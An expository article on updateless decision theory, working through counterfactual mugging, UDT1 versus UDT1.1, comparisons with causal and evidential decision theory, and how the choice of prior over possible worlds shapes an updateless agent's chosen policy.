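# Updateless decision theory and the choice of prior over possible worlds

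## How an updateless agent chooses a policy

Decision theory studies how an agent should act when it is uncertain about its situation. Usually, the agent starts with probabilities, revises them when it observes something, and then takes the act with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) does not revise its probabilities. It uses the ones it started with to rank whole plans for responding to anything it might observe. It then carries out the top-ranked plan, even when its observations have since ruled out most of the possibilities that made that plan rank highest.

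Wei Dai first described the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), a post on the discussion site LessWrong, where much of the later work also appeared. The updateless plan and the usual account lead to the same acts in ordinary problems, but they differ when some part of the world responds to what the agent would have done in a situation it never meets.

### Worlds, policies and the prior

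A commuter must decide whether to carry an umbrella. The day may go in three ways: a grey morning and then rain, with probability 0.3; a grey morning that stays dry, with probability 0.2; or a blue morning that stays dry, with probability 0.5. Each of these is a world, a complete way things might go. The three probabilities make up the commuter's prior, the weights on worlds before any observation. The observation is the colour of the sky, and the acts are carrying the umbrella and leaving it at home. Carrying the umbrella lowers the commuter's utility by 1, and getting soaked lowers it by 10.

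A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might receive. With two observations and two acts there are four policies:

| Policy | Expected utility under the prior |
|---|---|
| Carry only under a grey sky | −0.5 |
| Always carry | −1 |
| Never carry | −3 |
| Carry only under a blue sky | −3.5 |

The updateless rule is to choose the policy π that maximises

EU(π) = Σ P(w) · U(w, π),

where the sum runs over all worlds w, P(w) is the prior weight of w, and U(w, π) is the utility of w if the agent follows π throughout. (If a world still contains chance events, U(w, π) is an average over them.) Here the rule selects "carry only under a grey sky".

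An updating agent behaves the same way but calculates differently. When it sees a grey sky, it raises the probability of rain from 0.3 to 0.6, compares a certain loss of 1 from carrying the umbrella with an expected loss of 6 from leaving it, and carries it. When it sees a blue sky, it leaves the umbrella at home. The two agents agree because what the commuter does under a grey sky makes no difference to worlds with a blue one, so the sum splits into a separate part for each observation. Conditioning on an observation divides its part by a constant, which does not change how the acts in that part rank.

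The formula also covers cases where the sum does not split. U(w, π) takes the entire policy as an argument, so the payoff in one world may depend on what the agent would do after an observation it never makes in that world. This cross-branch dependence is what can make an updateless agent and an updating agent disagree.

### The counterfactual mugging

The standard example is from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who reliably predicts people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent first learns all this after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the money.

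| Policy | Asked branch (tails) | Paid branch (heads) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −$100 | +$10,000 | $4,950 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With a prior of one half on each branch, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, so an updateless agent pays. An updating agent assigns probability 1 to the branch where it is asked to pay. Paying there costs it $100 and brings nothing, so it refuses. A different prior can make the updateless agent refuse too, but the prior doesn't affect the updating agent's choice, because it no longer counts the branch where it would receive $10,000.

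Nesov rules out the easy reasons for paying. The agent will never meet Omega again, so a reputation for paying has no value. He also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, which makes the $10,000 purely counterfactual, so someone who believes in many physical worlds cannot justify paying on the grounds that nearly half of them contain a richer copy of him.

The two main reactions both appear in the comments under the post. One reader suggested imagining that the coin had landed the other way and Omega apologised, saying it would have paid $10,000 but had worked out that the agent would refuse to give up $100. Anyone hearing this would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, which means paying when asked. Another reader replied that this was a different situation, because the coin has landed, the agent has lost, and paying now cannot raise the chance of a prize.

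A symmetric variant makes a stronger case against refusing. Suppose that Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then hands over $10,000 if the agent would have paid after the other result. An updating agent refuses in both branches, because paying in one branch has no effect on the prize in that branch, and so it gets nothing. An agent that pays in both branches gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands. The variant does not settle Nesov's original case, where an agent who pays after tails does end up $100 poorer, but it shows that updating can leave an agent worse off in every branch, not just after an unlucky result.

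### Why an agent would bind itself in advance

Before the toss, an updating agent values the policy of paying at $4,950, just as an updateless agent does, because it has observed nothing yet and still assigns a probability of one half to each outcome. It can also foresee that it will refuse to pay if the coin lands tails, so it has a reason to commit in advance to paying.

Nesov describes one way to commit to paying, which is to sign a contract with a third party under which the agent loses $1,000 if it ever turns Omega down. Refusing then costs $1,000 and paying costs $100, so even an agent that updates will pay. The contract would be worth signing for any fee below $4,950. In the problem as Nesov states it, the agent learns of the game too late to sign one. An updateless agent doesn't need the contract. The LessWrong wiki's entry *Updateless Decision Theory* describes such an agent as behaving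 as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, without having to think of each one beforehand.

The wiki entry classifies the updating agent's problem as dynamic inconsistency, a conflict between what an agent wants at one time and what it wants at another. In people, a familiar cause is impatience. Someone may value $100 in one week as highly as $200 in two weeks, yet clearly prefer the $200 if both dates are a year later. In the counterfactual mugging, a similar conflict arises because the agent's probabilities change, even though its tastes stay the same.

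Wolfgang Schwarz offers more exact terms in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*. A plan is rationally choosable if the agent could rationally choose it in advance while certain of following it. It is rationally implementable if, at each point of choice, the agent could rationally do what the plan prescribes. The principle of dynamic consistency requires that a plan be choosable if and only if it is implementable. For an updating agent, "pay when asked" is choosable but not implementable.

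An agent that could rewrite its own program would not need a contract, because it could replace its decision procedure. Diffractor (2024) concludes in *UDT1.01* that designing a decision procedure for an artificial agent is wasted work if the agent will predictably discard it as soon as it can. This is an argument for making agents reflectively stable, meaning that they see no gain in replacing their own decision procedure.

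The same problem can arise without a being that has Omega's powers, as a card game in *Embedded Agency* (2019) shows. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob cannot see her face, but he reasons well about how she plays. If Alice shows a low card, p is 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50¢. If she never shows her card, Bob can only answer one half, and she loses 25¢ each time. Before the draw, she would therefore like to commit visibly to secrecy. But once she has seen a low card, keeping it hidden costs her 25¢, and the policy would have helped her only if she had drawn a high card.

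Threats and promises have a related structure. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert and will take her to town only if he predicts that she will pay him $10,000 on arrival. An updating agent would gain nothing by paying once in town, so the driver foresees that she won't pay and leaves her in the desert. Likewise, someone who would retaliate against a thief even at a loss to herself may never have to, because thieves who know this will leave her alone. Standard game theory nevertheless excludes such threats because it requires that a threat be worth carrying out when the time comes, and retaliating after the theft would only add to the victim's loss. The wiki entry says that UDT involves rejecting this requirement, because the threat is worth making if the occasion to carry it out is rare enough.

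Some people accept these recommendations but don't regard them as decision theory. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* attributes them to a separate consideration, something like cooperation with one's past self, and claims that the practical advice stays exactly the same. On this view, a person who refuses to pay Omega has chosen correctly between two acts but has failed to cooperate with their past self. Defenders of UDT recognize a single standard, by which the best act is the one the best policy assigns. Both sides accept the $4,950 figure but disagree about whether "rational" applies first to acts or to policies.

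### Worlds as programs

Dai's 2009 post makes the calculation concrete by treating worlds as computer programs. It describes an artificial agent whose decisions come from a program S. The input to S is X, a string of bits containing all the agent's memories and sensory data, and the output is Y, the decision. To choose an act, the agent works out what would follow if S returned Y on input X, and compares this with what would follow from some other output.

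When S returns Y on input X, some consequences are direct, as when a larger program runs S as a subroutine on X, receives Y and continues accordingly. Other consequences are logical. A program may contain no copy of S but a different subroutine that always gives the same answers, so what the program does also varies with what S returns. Omega's prediction is an example, because it takes place elsewhere, perhaps by quite different means, yet its result follows the output of S. Dai then treats the physical universe as another program that contains S, so preferences about the universe become preferences about how a program runs.

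His agent has three components:

- a list of world programs ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩, covering the universes that the agent may inhabit or otherwise cares about;
- a utility function over vectors ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩, where E1 is an execution history of P1 (a full record of one way it might run), E2 is an execution history of P2, and so on;
- a "mathematical intuition", which takes each possible output Y and gives a probability for every such vector on the supposition that S returns Y.

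The agent needs the third component because it cannot simply run the world programs and look. They contain S, whose output is the very thing in question, and no real agent can see all the logical consequences of a choice. Dai left open how a mathematical intuition would work and used it as a placeholder. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the resulting rule as follows, with M for the mathematical intuition and E for a vector of histories:

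EU_X(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E).

On input X the agent returns the output Y for which this sum, taken over all E, is largest.

The prior is part of the utility function, not a separate item in the list. Dai observes that when the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, a probability for each program and a utility function over its histories are enough to represent them. The agent's overall utility is then U(E) = Σ P(i) · u(i, E_i), where P(i) is the probability of the i-th program.

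Dai models the counterfactual mugging with a program that takes the result of the coin as its input. (In his version Omega asks after heads and pays after tails.) The agent's balance starts at $100. On heads the program runs S and subtracts $100 if the output is to give the money. On tails it runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on heads, and adds $10,000 if the prediction is to give. If the prediction is perfect, giving leads to a balance of $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves $100 either way, so the difference is $4,950, as before. Giving is still better with an imperfect prediction, as long as a decision to give makes the prediction "give" more likely by more than one percentage point, because the prize is a hundred times larger than the payment.

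The agent never revises the probability of heads in this procedure. World programs that do not depend on S's output for input X add the same amount to every option's score, so the agent can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the rest. In most problems this has the same effect as updating, as another of Dai's examples shows. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball is red and earns a logarithmic score, which rewards accurate probabilities. To maximise its average score over all orders of drawing, the agent should state the number of red balls left divided by the number of balls left, which is 1/2 at first and 4/9 if the first ball was red. Bayesian updating gives the same answers, but the agent reaches them by comparing outputs under a fixed prior.

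A causal decision theorist can object that the modeller decides the answer to the counterfactual mugging when writing the program. In Dai's version, the prediction depends on the output of S. Someone who thinks Omega's past prediction would have been the same had the agent acted differently would write it as a constant, and the same procedure would then recommend refusal. The formalism makes the dependence explicit and computes with it, but the reason for including it has to come from elsewhere, such as the stipulation that Omega reliably predicts what the agent does.

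### Choosing the whole mapping at once

The 2009 rule, now called UDT1, chooses an output for the input it receives. Dai had assumed that this would amount to choosing the best overall strategy, because the rule accounts for logical connections between different runs of S. In February 2010 he published an apparent counter-example and a fix in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)*.

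In the example, two copies of an agent each learn their number, 1 or 2, and choose option A or option B without communicating. Each receives $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match. Given the input 1, UDT1 compares A with B. Nothing in the problem favours either letter, so the two options may well come out equal, in which case UDT1 breaks the tie by a fixed rule, such as taking the earlier letter. The copy numbered 2 goes through the same steps and breaks the tie in the same way, so both choose A and receive nothing.

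With a suitable mathematical intuition M, the copies would coordinate. If M is certain on input 1 that copy 2 will choose B, and certain on input 2 that copy 1 will choose A, then copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and the pair collects $20. But such an intuition already contains the plan that the agent was supposed to work out.

UDT1.1, the corrected version, looks for the plan directly. In McAllister's notation the agent considers every mapping f from inputs to outputs and computes

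EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E).

An updateless agent finds the best mapping f* before it consults its input X, then returns f*(X). In the example there are four mappings. The two that give both copies the same letter are worth $0, and the two that give them different letters are worth $20. Because the search doesn't use the input, both copies do the same calculation and choose the same mapping, using the same rule to break the tie. Each copy then applies that mapping to its own input, and they return different letters.

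The wiki entry gives another case, in which UDT1 can go wrong without a tie. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing unless a simulation of the agent that sees the opposite result makes the same choice. If a UDT1 agent's prior leads it to expect its counterpart to choose $10, its best reply is also $10, and the counterpart can reason the same way. UDT1.1 compares whole mappings and takes $20. Diffractor describes this as a game between versions of one agent that have the same utility function but different observations. Such a game can have equilibria, where no player gains by changing only its own move, that are worse for everyone than some other combination of moves. To be sure of getting the best combination, the agent has to choose all the moves together.

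A policy, as defined at the start, is such a mapping. If the utility function splits into a weight for each world program and a utility for its history, then EU(f) becomes a sum over worlds of the weight P(w) times the utility that M leads the agent to expect in w under f. This is the formula Σ P(w) · U(w, π), with the mathematical intuition supplying U(w, π). The agent's observations no longer affect which policy is best. They determine which entry of the policy the agent carries out or, in Diffractor's phrase, they are "for locating yourself". The search is much larger, however, because each additional observation multiplies the number of policies by the number of available acts.

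### Causal, evidential and ex ante approaches

The two leading rivals to UDT both evaluate single acts using the agent's current, updated beliefs. Evidential decision theory recommends the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the agent's taking it, so being a sign of good outcomes counts in an act's favour. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would cause. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes this as setting the act directly in a causal graph and cutting the links from its causes.

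Once Omega has asked for the money, both causal and evidential decision theory recommend refusing. They differ over when an agent would have committed to paying. The wiki entry supposes that Omega predicts the agent's choice by scanning the agent and running a copy. In that case, a causal agent will commit before the scan, because the commitment then affects what the copy does. It will not commit after the scan, even if the coin has not yet landed. An evidential agent will commit at any time before it learns the result of the toss, if it sees its decision as strongly correlated with the copy's.

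The case is more complicated if the agent suspects it may be the copy. Suppose Omega runs the copy only after heads, and an agent hearing the request thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy. If it is the copy, paying causes the original to receive $10,000, and if it is the original, paying costs $100. A causal agent that cares about the original's money then values paying at $4,950, even after updating on everything it knows.

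Philosophers and economists have also studied this kind of agreement. They call a policy ex ante optimal if it is best as judged before any observation arrives, which is the standard that UDT1.1 applies. The philosopher Christopher Meacham has defended a rule similar to the updateless one. An earlier paper, published in 1997 by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, describes a driver whose route has two identical exits and who, on reaching one, cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which is highest at p = 2/3.

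When the driver finds himself at an exit, he still endorses that policy if he bases his beliefs about where he is on how often the policy brings him to each exit. At p = 2/3 he always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so he gives probability 3/5 to being at the first. Continuing is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and leaving is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Since the two are equal, causal reasoning gives him no reason to depart from the policy.

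*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) recounts Piccione and Rubinstein's result that, in their setting, every ex ante optimal policy passes the causal test if the agent has beliefs of this sort. But a policy can pass without being optimal. According to the paper, a policy passes exactly when no small shift of probability towards any act would raise its ex ante expected utility. A very different policy may still score higher, much as two copies of an agent can each settle for $10 when $20 was available.

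## When the prior changes the chosen policy

Cross-branch dependence, which distinguishes the Omega problem from the commuter's umbrella decision, also determines which parts of the prior affect a choice. The weights of worlds that the agent's observation rules out make no difference unless the problem has this dependence. When it does, some of these weights matter, and the agent may act differently because of a world it knows is not its own.

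### When the sum splits

Suppose that the agent makes one observation in each world w, called o(w), and that its policy has no influence on which observation that is. Suppose also that the payoff in w depends only on the act the agent takes after o(w). Then U(w, π) equals u(w, π(o(w))), where u(w, a) is the utility of w if the agent takes act a there. Grouping worlds by observation gives

EU(π) = Σ_o [ Σ_{w: o(w) = o} P(w) · u(w, π(o)) ].

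Each bracket contains a single entry of the policy, π(o). A policy can combine any act after one observation with any act after another, so the agent maximises the total by maximising each bracket separately. Let P(o) be the total prior weight of the worlds where the agent observes o. Since P(w) = P(o) · P(w | o) for each of these worlds, the bracket equals

P(o) · Σ P(w | o) · u(w, π(o)).

The sum is the expected utility of the act under updated probabilities, which is what an updating agent maximises. P(o) is a positive constant, so it does not change which act is best. The two agents therefore have the same best acts after every observation with positive prior probability.

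In the umbrella problem, the bracketed term for a grey sky is −0.5 if the commuter carries the umbrella and −3 if not. Dividing these values by 0.5, the prior probability of a grey sky, gives −1 and −6, the expected utilities for a commuter who updates on seeing a grey sky.

In problems like this, the prior still affects the policy, but only through the relative weights of worlds that share an observation. The commuter should carry the umbrella under a grey sky if rainy worlds make up more than a tenth of the total weight of grey worlds. Making blue mornings ten times as common relative to grey ones would not change what the commuter should do under either sky.

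### Predicting the urn without updating

Dai's urn, which holds five red and five white balls, is a slightly harder case because the agent makes ten predictions in each world. The sum still splits into separate parts because the total score adds up the scores for each draw, each draw's score depends on one prediction, and the predictions don't affect the balls.

There are 10!, or 3,628,800, orders in which the balls can come out, and the prior gives them equal weight. Half begin with a red ball. Of these 1,814,400 orders, 806,400 continue with another red ball and 1,008,000 with a white one. If the policy is to state probability q after a single red ball, that entry contributes

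(2/9) · log₂ q + (5/18) · log₂(1 − q)

to the expected score. Here 2/9 is the share of all orders that begin red, red, and 5/18 is the share that begin red, white. The expression is largest when q is 2/9 divided by the sum of the two shares, which gives the same 4/9 as updating. The orders that begin with a white ball keep their weight, but their scores do not depend on what the agent would say after a red one.

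The sample run in *Towards a New Decision Theory* ends with a total score of about −7.98. Every other order gives the same total, because there are 252 possible sequences of colours and the probabilities the agent assigns to the colours it sees always multiply to 1/252. An agent that stated one half before every draw would score −10. The updateless agent thus makes full use of what it sees. In a comment on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, describes learning in general as reacting to new information in the way one's past self would have wanted.

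A different prior would change the predictions. If a fair coin decided each ball's colour, the agent should still give the next ball a 1/2 chance of being red after seeing one red ball. If every number of red balls from zero to ten were equally likely, it should give a 2/3 chance. An updating agent would give the same answers, so the choice of prior matters here as much as it does in ordinary Bayesian reasoning.

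### When an act matters in other branches

In the counterfactual mugging, the policy's entry for "Omega asks for $100" affects both branches. Let q be the prior weight of the paid branch, so that the asked branch has weight 1 − q. The policy of refusing is worth nothing, and the policy of paying is worth

10,000q − 100(1 − q).

The first term comes from a world where Omega never makes the request. Conditioning on the request deletes that term and divides the other by 1 − q. As before, the division doesn't change which policy is chosen, but the deletion does.

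The same comparison works for any observation o and any two acts a and b, with the rest of the policy held fixed. Let G be the amount by which a beats b in expected utility once the agent has updated on o. Let L be the amount by which b beats a in all the worlds where the agent does not observe o, each multiplied by its prior weight. An updating agent takes a whenever G is positive. An updateless agent takes b if

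L > P(o) · G.

An updateless agent and an agent that updates on its observations, given the same prior, agree when the response to each observation affects payoffs only in worlds where that observation occurs. They can disagree in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. Let q be the prior probability of heads. A policy of refusing saves $100 with probability 1 − q but forgoes $10,000 with probability q, so the updateless agent pays if q is greater than 1/101. The updating agent refuses whatever the value of q, because it already knows the coin landed tails when it is asked to pay.

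This comparison holds the rest of the policy fixed, so it can miss gains that require changing several entries together, as in the earlier choice between $10 and $20.

Economists study two properties of choice over time that are relevant here: dynamic consistency, under which an agent follows the plan it would have made earlier, and consequentialism, under which a choice made after an event ignores what would have happened if the event had not occurred. Galanis (2019), in *Dynamic Consistency, Valuable Information and Subjective Beliefs*, calls them the basis of backward induction, the method of solving a problem in stages by starting from the last. Both are compatible with expected utility and Bayesian updating, so an agent can have both in ordinary problems, but in the mugging it has to give one up. The updating agent keeps consequentialism and abandons the plan it would have made before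 the toss, while the updateless agent follows that plan and gives up consequentialism.

In a dialogue in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness*, a Bayesian critic argues that this is harmless because updateless agents depart from the best play within their own branch only when links to other branches give them a good reason. The reply is that the reason is only as good as the prior, which determines how much those other branches count.

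### How much weight the paid branch needs

If Omega predicts perfectly, paying is the better policy when 10,000q is greater than 100(1 − q), which means

q > 100/10,100 ≈ 0.99%.

The usual prior of one half is far above this threshold, so the agent does not need to be sure that the coin was fair. It should pay even if it thinks the coin had only a 2% chance of landing on the side that brings the prize. But if it puts that chance at 0.5%, paying is worth $50 minus $99.50, an expected loss of $49.50, and the agent should refuse under the same theory.

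The threshold applies when utility rises in proportion to money. More generally, q must exceed L/(L + G), where L is the utility lost by paying and G is the utility gained from the prize. For someone with $1,000 whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth, the threshold is about 4.2%.

The agent needs a source for q. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* asks where the two probabilities of 1/2 in the usual calculation come from, and the immediate answer is that Omega described the coin as fair. But the story does not itself supply the prior, as *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* points out. The coin has already landed tails when the story begins, so whoever applies the theory must construct a prior in which it could have landed heads.

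Omega's accuracy matters too. Suppose the coin is fair and Omega predicts correctly with probability r, whether the agent is a payer or a refuser. A payer wins the prize after heads with probability r, and a refuser wins it by mistake with probability 1 − r. Then

EU(pay) = 0.5 × 10,000r − 0.5 × 100 = 5,000r − 50

EU(refuse) = 0.5 × 10,000(1 − r) = 5,000 − 5,000r.

Paying is better when r is above 0.505. At that threshold, payers win after heads 50.5% of the time and refusers 49.5%, the same margin of one percentage point found earlier for Dai's program.

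The two thresholds combine into one condition, q > 1/(1 + 100(2r − 1)). A less accurate predictor has to be offset by a heavier paid branch:

| Omega's accuracy | Weight the paid branch must exceed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.99% |
| 90% | 1.2% |
| 60% | 4.8% |
| 51% | 33.3% |
| 50.5% | 50% |
| 50% | No weight is enough |

These figures assume that Omega is equally accurate about payers and refusers. If nine people in ten would pay, a predictor that always outputs "pay" is right 90% of the time, but nobody has a reason to pay, because refusers win the prize as often as payers.

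### A world that rewards refusers

So far, only the two sides of Omega's coin have counted. A comment under *Counterfactual Mugging* adds a second being, No-mega, which never asks for anything. No-mega predicts what the agent would do if Omega asked it for $100, and pays $10,000 if the answer is that it would refuse. With a perfect predictor in each world, the payoffs are:

| World | Prior weight | Policy: pay Omega | Policy: refuse Omega |
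|---|---|---|---|
| Asked branch | α | −$100 | $0 |
| Paid branch | β | +$10,000 | $0 |
| No-mega's world | γ | $0 | +$10,000 |

Paying is worth 10,000β − 100α and refusing is worth 10,000γ, so the agent should pay if

β − γ > α/100.

If the prior assigns 0.35 to each of the asked and paid branches and 0.30 to No-mega's world, paying is worth $3,465 and refusing is worth $3,000. If it assigns 0.30 to each branch and 0.40 to No-mega's world, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing is worth $4,000. In both cases the agent faces Omega, the coin has landed tails, and the agent is certain that it is not in No-mega's world. An updateless agent still pays under the first prior and refuses under the second, while an updating agent refuses under both.

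If Omega's coin is fair, so that α and β are equal, the agent should pay as long as No-mega's world has a weight below 99/299, or about 33%. A commenter on Nesov's post used a prize only ten times the payment and got a threshold of 9/29, or about 31%. Raising the prizes further would not push the threshold above one third, because No-mega always pays a refuser, while Omega pays only after heads.

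Other readers doubted that No-mega should count. One argued that once Omega has appeared, it almost certainly exists, while the probability that No-mega exists is still negligible. Someone else replied that this reasoning relies on updating, which the theory excludes. A third reader defended ignoring No-mega, arguing that seeing Omega is far more probable than seeing Omega while No-mega watches. He then withdrew the argument because he had assumed that his response to Omega could matter only in worlds that contain Omega.

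A better reply is that opposite rewards may cancel. For any being that pays refusers, we can imagine another that pays people who would hand over the money. If a world of the second kind has weight δ, the condition for paying becomes β + δ − γ > α/100, and γ and δ drop out if they are equal. But the balance may have to be very close. Suppose Omega's two branches each have a weight of one in a billion, and the other two worlds each have a weight of about one in a million. The agent should then refuse if γ is larger than δ by just two parts in a thousand. *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* uses the same mechanism in its Lizard World example, where lizards reward agents for following the policy that updating would recommend.

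The policy can still give different responses to requests that come with different observations. If No-mega checked only how the agent responds to a request made on a Tuesday, the agent could refuse on Tuesdays and pay Omega on every other day. The agent can't separate the two cases this way when No-mega tests exactly the observation the agent has made.

### Why shared evidence does not bring the agents together

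Bayesians usually answer the complaint that priors are arbitrary by saying that evidence eventually overwhelms them. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 supports this answer. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises the theorem as the claim that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree, given enough common data.

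QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives the exact statement. Let P and Q be two priors over infinite sequences of observations, and suppose that every event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. After n observations, each prior yields a conditional distribution over the entire future. As n grows, the largest difference between the probabilities that these two distributions give to the same event goes to zero with probability 1 under Q. If the two priors give probability zero to exactly the same events, it goes to zero with probability 1 under both.

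The proof tracks Z_n, the probability that Q gave to the first n observations divided by the probability that P gave to them. Under the theorem's condition, Z_n converges to a finite limit Z, which is positive with probability 1 under Q. After n observations, the two agents' probabilities for the rest of the sequence differ by a factor of Z/Z_n, which approaches 1 as n grows. Their predictions therefore converge, even though they may always disagree about how probable the earlier observations were.

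QuantEcon simulates two agents watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. At first one gives heads a probability of 1/9 and the other 8/9, and d_0 is 0.99. After 600 tosses their probabilities for the next toss differ by about one percentage point, and d_600 is 0.23. (Strictly, a different theorem covers a coin with one fixed bias, because both agents had given probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%.)

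Merging can fail completely if the condition does not hold. Someone certain that a coin has a bias of 50% and someone certain that it has a bias of 60% will never agree, whatever they see, and d_n will stay at 1, because each is sure of a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible.

When the sum splits, the theorem is as useful for updateless agents as for updating ones. Two updateless forecasters with different priors then act as if they had conditioned on their observations, so their predictions converge just as those of updating forecasters do.

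The theorem doesn't help updateless agents in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose one agent gives the paid branch a weight of 50% and another gives it 0.5%. Omega tells both that the coin landed tails and lets them examine it for as long as they like, so they agree completely about what has happened and what will happen next. The first still pays and the second still refuses, because each compares policies using its original odds, which no evidence about how the coin landed can change. Two updating agents with these priors would both refuse.

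*A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* considers a version of the problem that repeats weekly. Omega returns each week and asks for another $100 based on the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid $10,000 in every week for which it predicted that the agent would pay after tails. If money has the same value each week, the calculation never changes, so the agent keeps paying even after handing over $10,000 in the first hundred weeks.

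*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* presents the policy's dependence on the prior as a serious drawback of the theory. According to the post, reasonable priors should reach agreement in practice, but updatelessness "throws that argument out the window". Evidence may correct an updating agent's poor prior, but an updateless agent can't rely on this when its actions affect branches that the evidence has ruled out.

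### Which decisions are affected

Updateless agents can still learn a good deal about a problem like Omega's. Suppose the agent examines the coin before the toss, and its prior gives equal odds that the coin is fair or that it lands on the side where Omega pays only once in a thousand tosses. Omega bases the prize on what the agent would have done if the same coin had landed the other way. The best policy is then to pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it is biased, since paying with the biased coin has an expected gain of $10 and an expected loss of $99.90. An agent that updated on the kind of coin but not on how it landed would do the same.

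The agent can do this because both branches that depend on its response to a request contain the same coin. It can discard every world whose payoff does not depend on its present act. If the remaining worlds all contain the same evidence, conditioning on that evidence rescales their weights by the same factor and does not change the decision. A long record of earlier tosses could therefore bring two updateless agents to agree about the coin's bias, and so about whether to pay, provided that the record appears in both branches. Conditioning can change the decision when the evidence rules out a world whose payoff still depends on the act. For example, if Omega based every prize on how the agent would respond to a losing toss of the biased coin, whichever coin Omega was using, paying when the agent sees the biased coin would be worth about $2,455 under the prior.

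In most everyday decisions, an agent's action after one observation does not affect the outcomes after another, so the agent can update without loss. A doctor's choice of treatment for one test result, for example, does not ordinarily affect patients with a different result.

Even when an act matters in other branches, the exact prior probabilities may not affect which policy is best. In the card game from *Embedded Agency*, suppose the card is high with probability h, and Bob knows this. If Alice never shows her card, Bob always answers h and she loses h² dollars. If she shows only low cards, she loses $1 whenever the card is high, for an average of h dollars. Since h² is less than h for every h strictly between 0 and 1, never showing the card is the better of the two policies, and an updateless Alice would hide a low card under any such prior.

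The weights matter most when other agents respond to a policy in opposing ways. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other. A driver who swerves gets 0, one who holds course against a driver who swerves gets 10, and a crash gives each of them −100. One driver must decide what to do if she sees the other holding course. She gives weight y to opponents who predict her response and do the opposite, and the remaining weight to opponents who never swerve. The policy of holding course is worth 10y − 100(1 − y), which is more than the 0 she gets from swerving if y is above 10/11, or about 91%.

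If two updateless drivers both set y at 95%, each expects to gain 4.5 by holding course. Each then sees that the other isn't going to swerve, but both still hold course and crash. Either driver would have swerved if she had set y at 80%. A comment under *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues that no rule independent of an agent's beliefs can settle when its acts should depend on what it learns about others. Agents with different priors may therefore commit to policies that work badly together before they can learn from each other.

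## What the weights on worlds mean

In the counterfactual mugging, an updateless agent that gives a weight of 50% to the branch where Omega pays out will pay Omega, and one that gives it 0.5% will refuse. Whether either agent has made a mistake depends on what the weights measure. One agent's weights may be worse than the other's if they are beliefs about how things are, but if they express what each agent values, both agents may be acting as they should.

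### Four readings

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Wei Dai lists four things that a weight on a possible world might be:

| Reading | What P(w) measures | When a prior is mistaken |
|---|---|---|
| One real world | Belief that w is the only real world | When it gives the real world too little weight |
| Location | Belief that the agent is in w, given that all worlds are real | When it misjudges where the agent is |
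| Degree of reality | How real w is | When it differs from the true degrees |
| Caring | How much the agent cares about what happens in w | Only if values can be mistaken |

If only one world is real, a prior can be inaccurate even when the agent had no way of knowing better. Dai argues that an agent that has observed nothing knows nothing about the process that makes one world real, so it has no basis for any particular weights. He adds that most possible worlds contain no life, so we would be extremely lucky to be alive if only one were real.

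On the location reading, it isn't luck that we are in a world with life, because every world is real and living things can only find themselves in worlds with life. But an agent that has observed nothing has no reason to think it is in one world rather than another, and it can't give them all the same weight. If there is one world for each whole number, equal weights add up to infinity when they are positive and to zero when they are zero, so they can't add up to 1. One reader objected that the number of possible arrangements of matter is finite. Dai replied that, even now, nobody can be sure of living in a finite world.

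If worlds have degrees of reality, the prior can be right or wrong about them, but the agent again knows nothing about what determines them. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, each branch has an objective weight, which another reader hoped would help. But these weights only compare branches within a quantum world, and infinitely many possible worlds don't obey quantum mechanics.

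Dai leans towards the caring reading because it best allows for arbitrary weights, since values can reasonably be arbitrary in a way that beliefs can't. He also considers whether evolution could have given us a sensible prior through our genes. He argues that we could trust such a prior only as far as evolution resembles Bayesian updating, and that the same question then arises about the prior that evolution started from.

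### Why choices cannot separate weights from utilities

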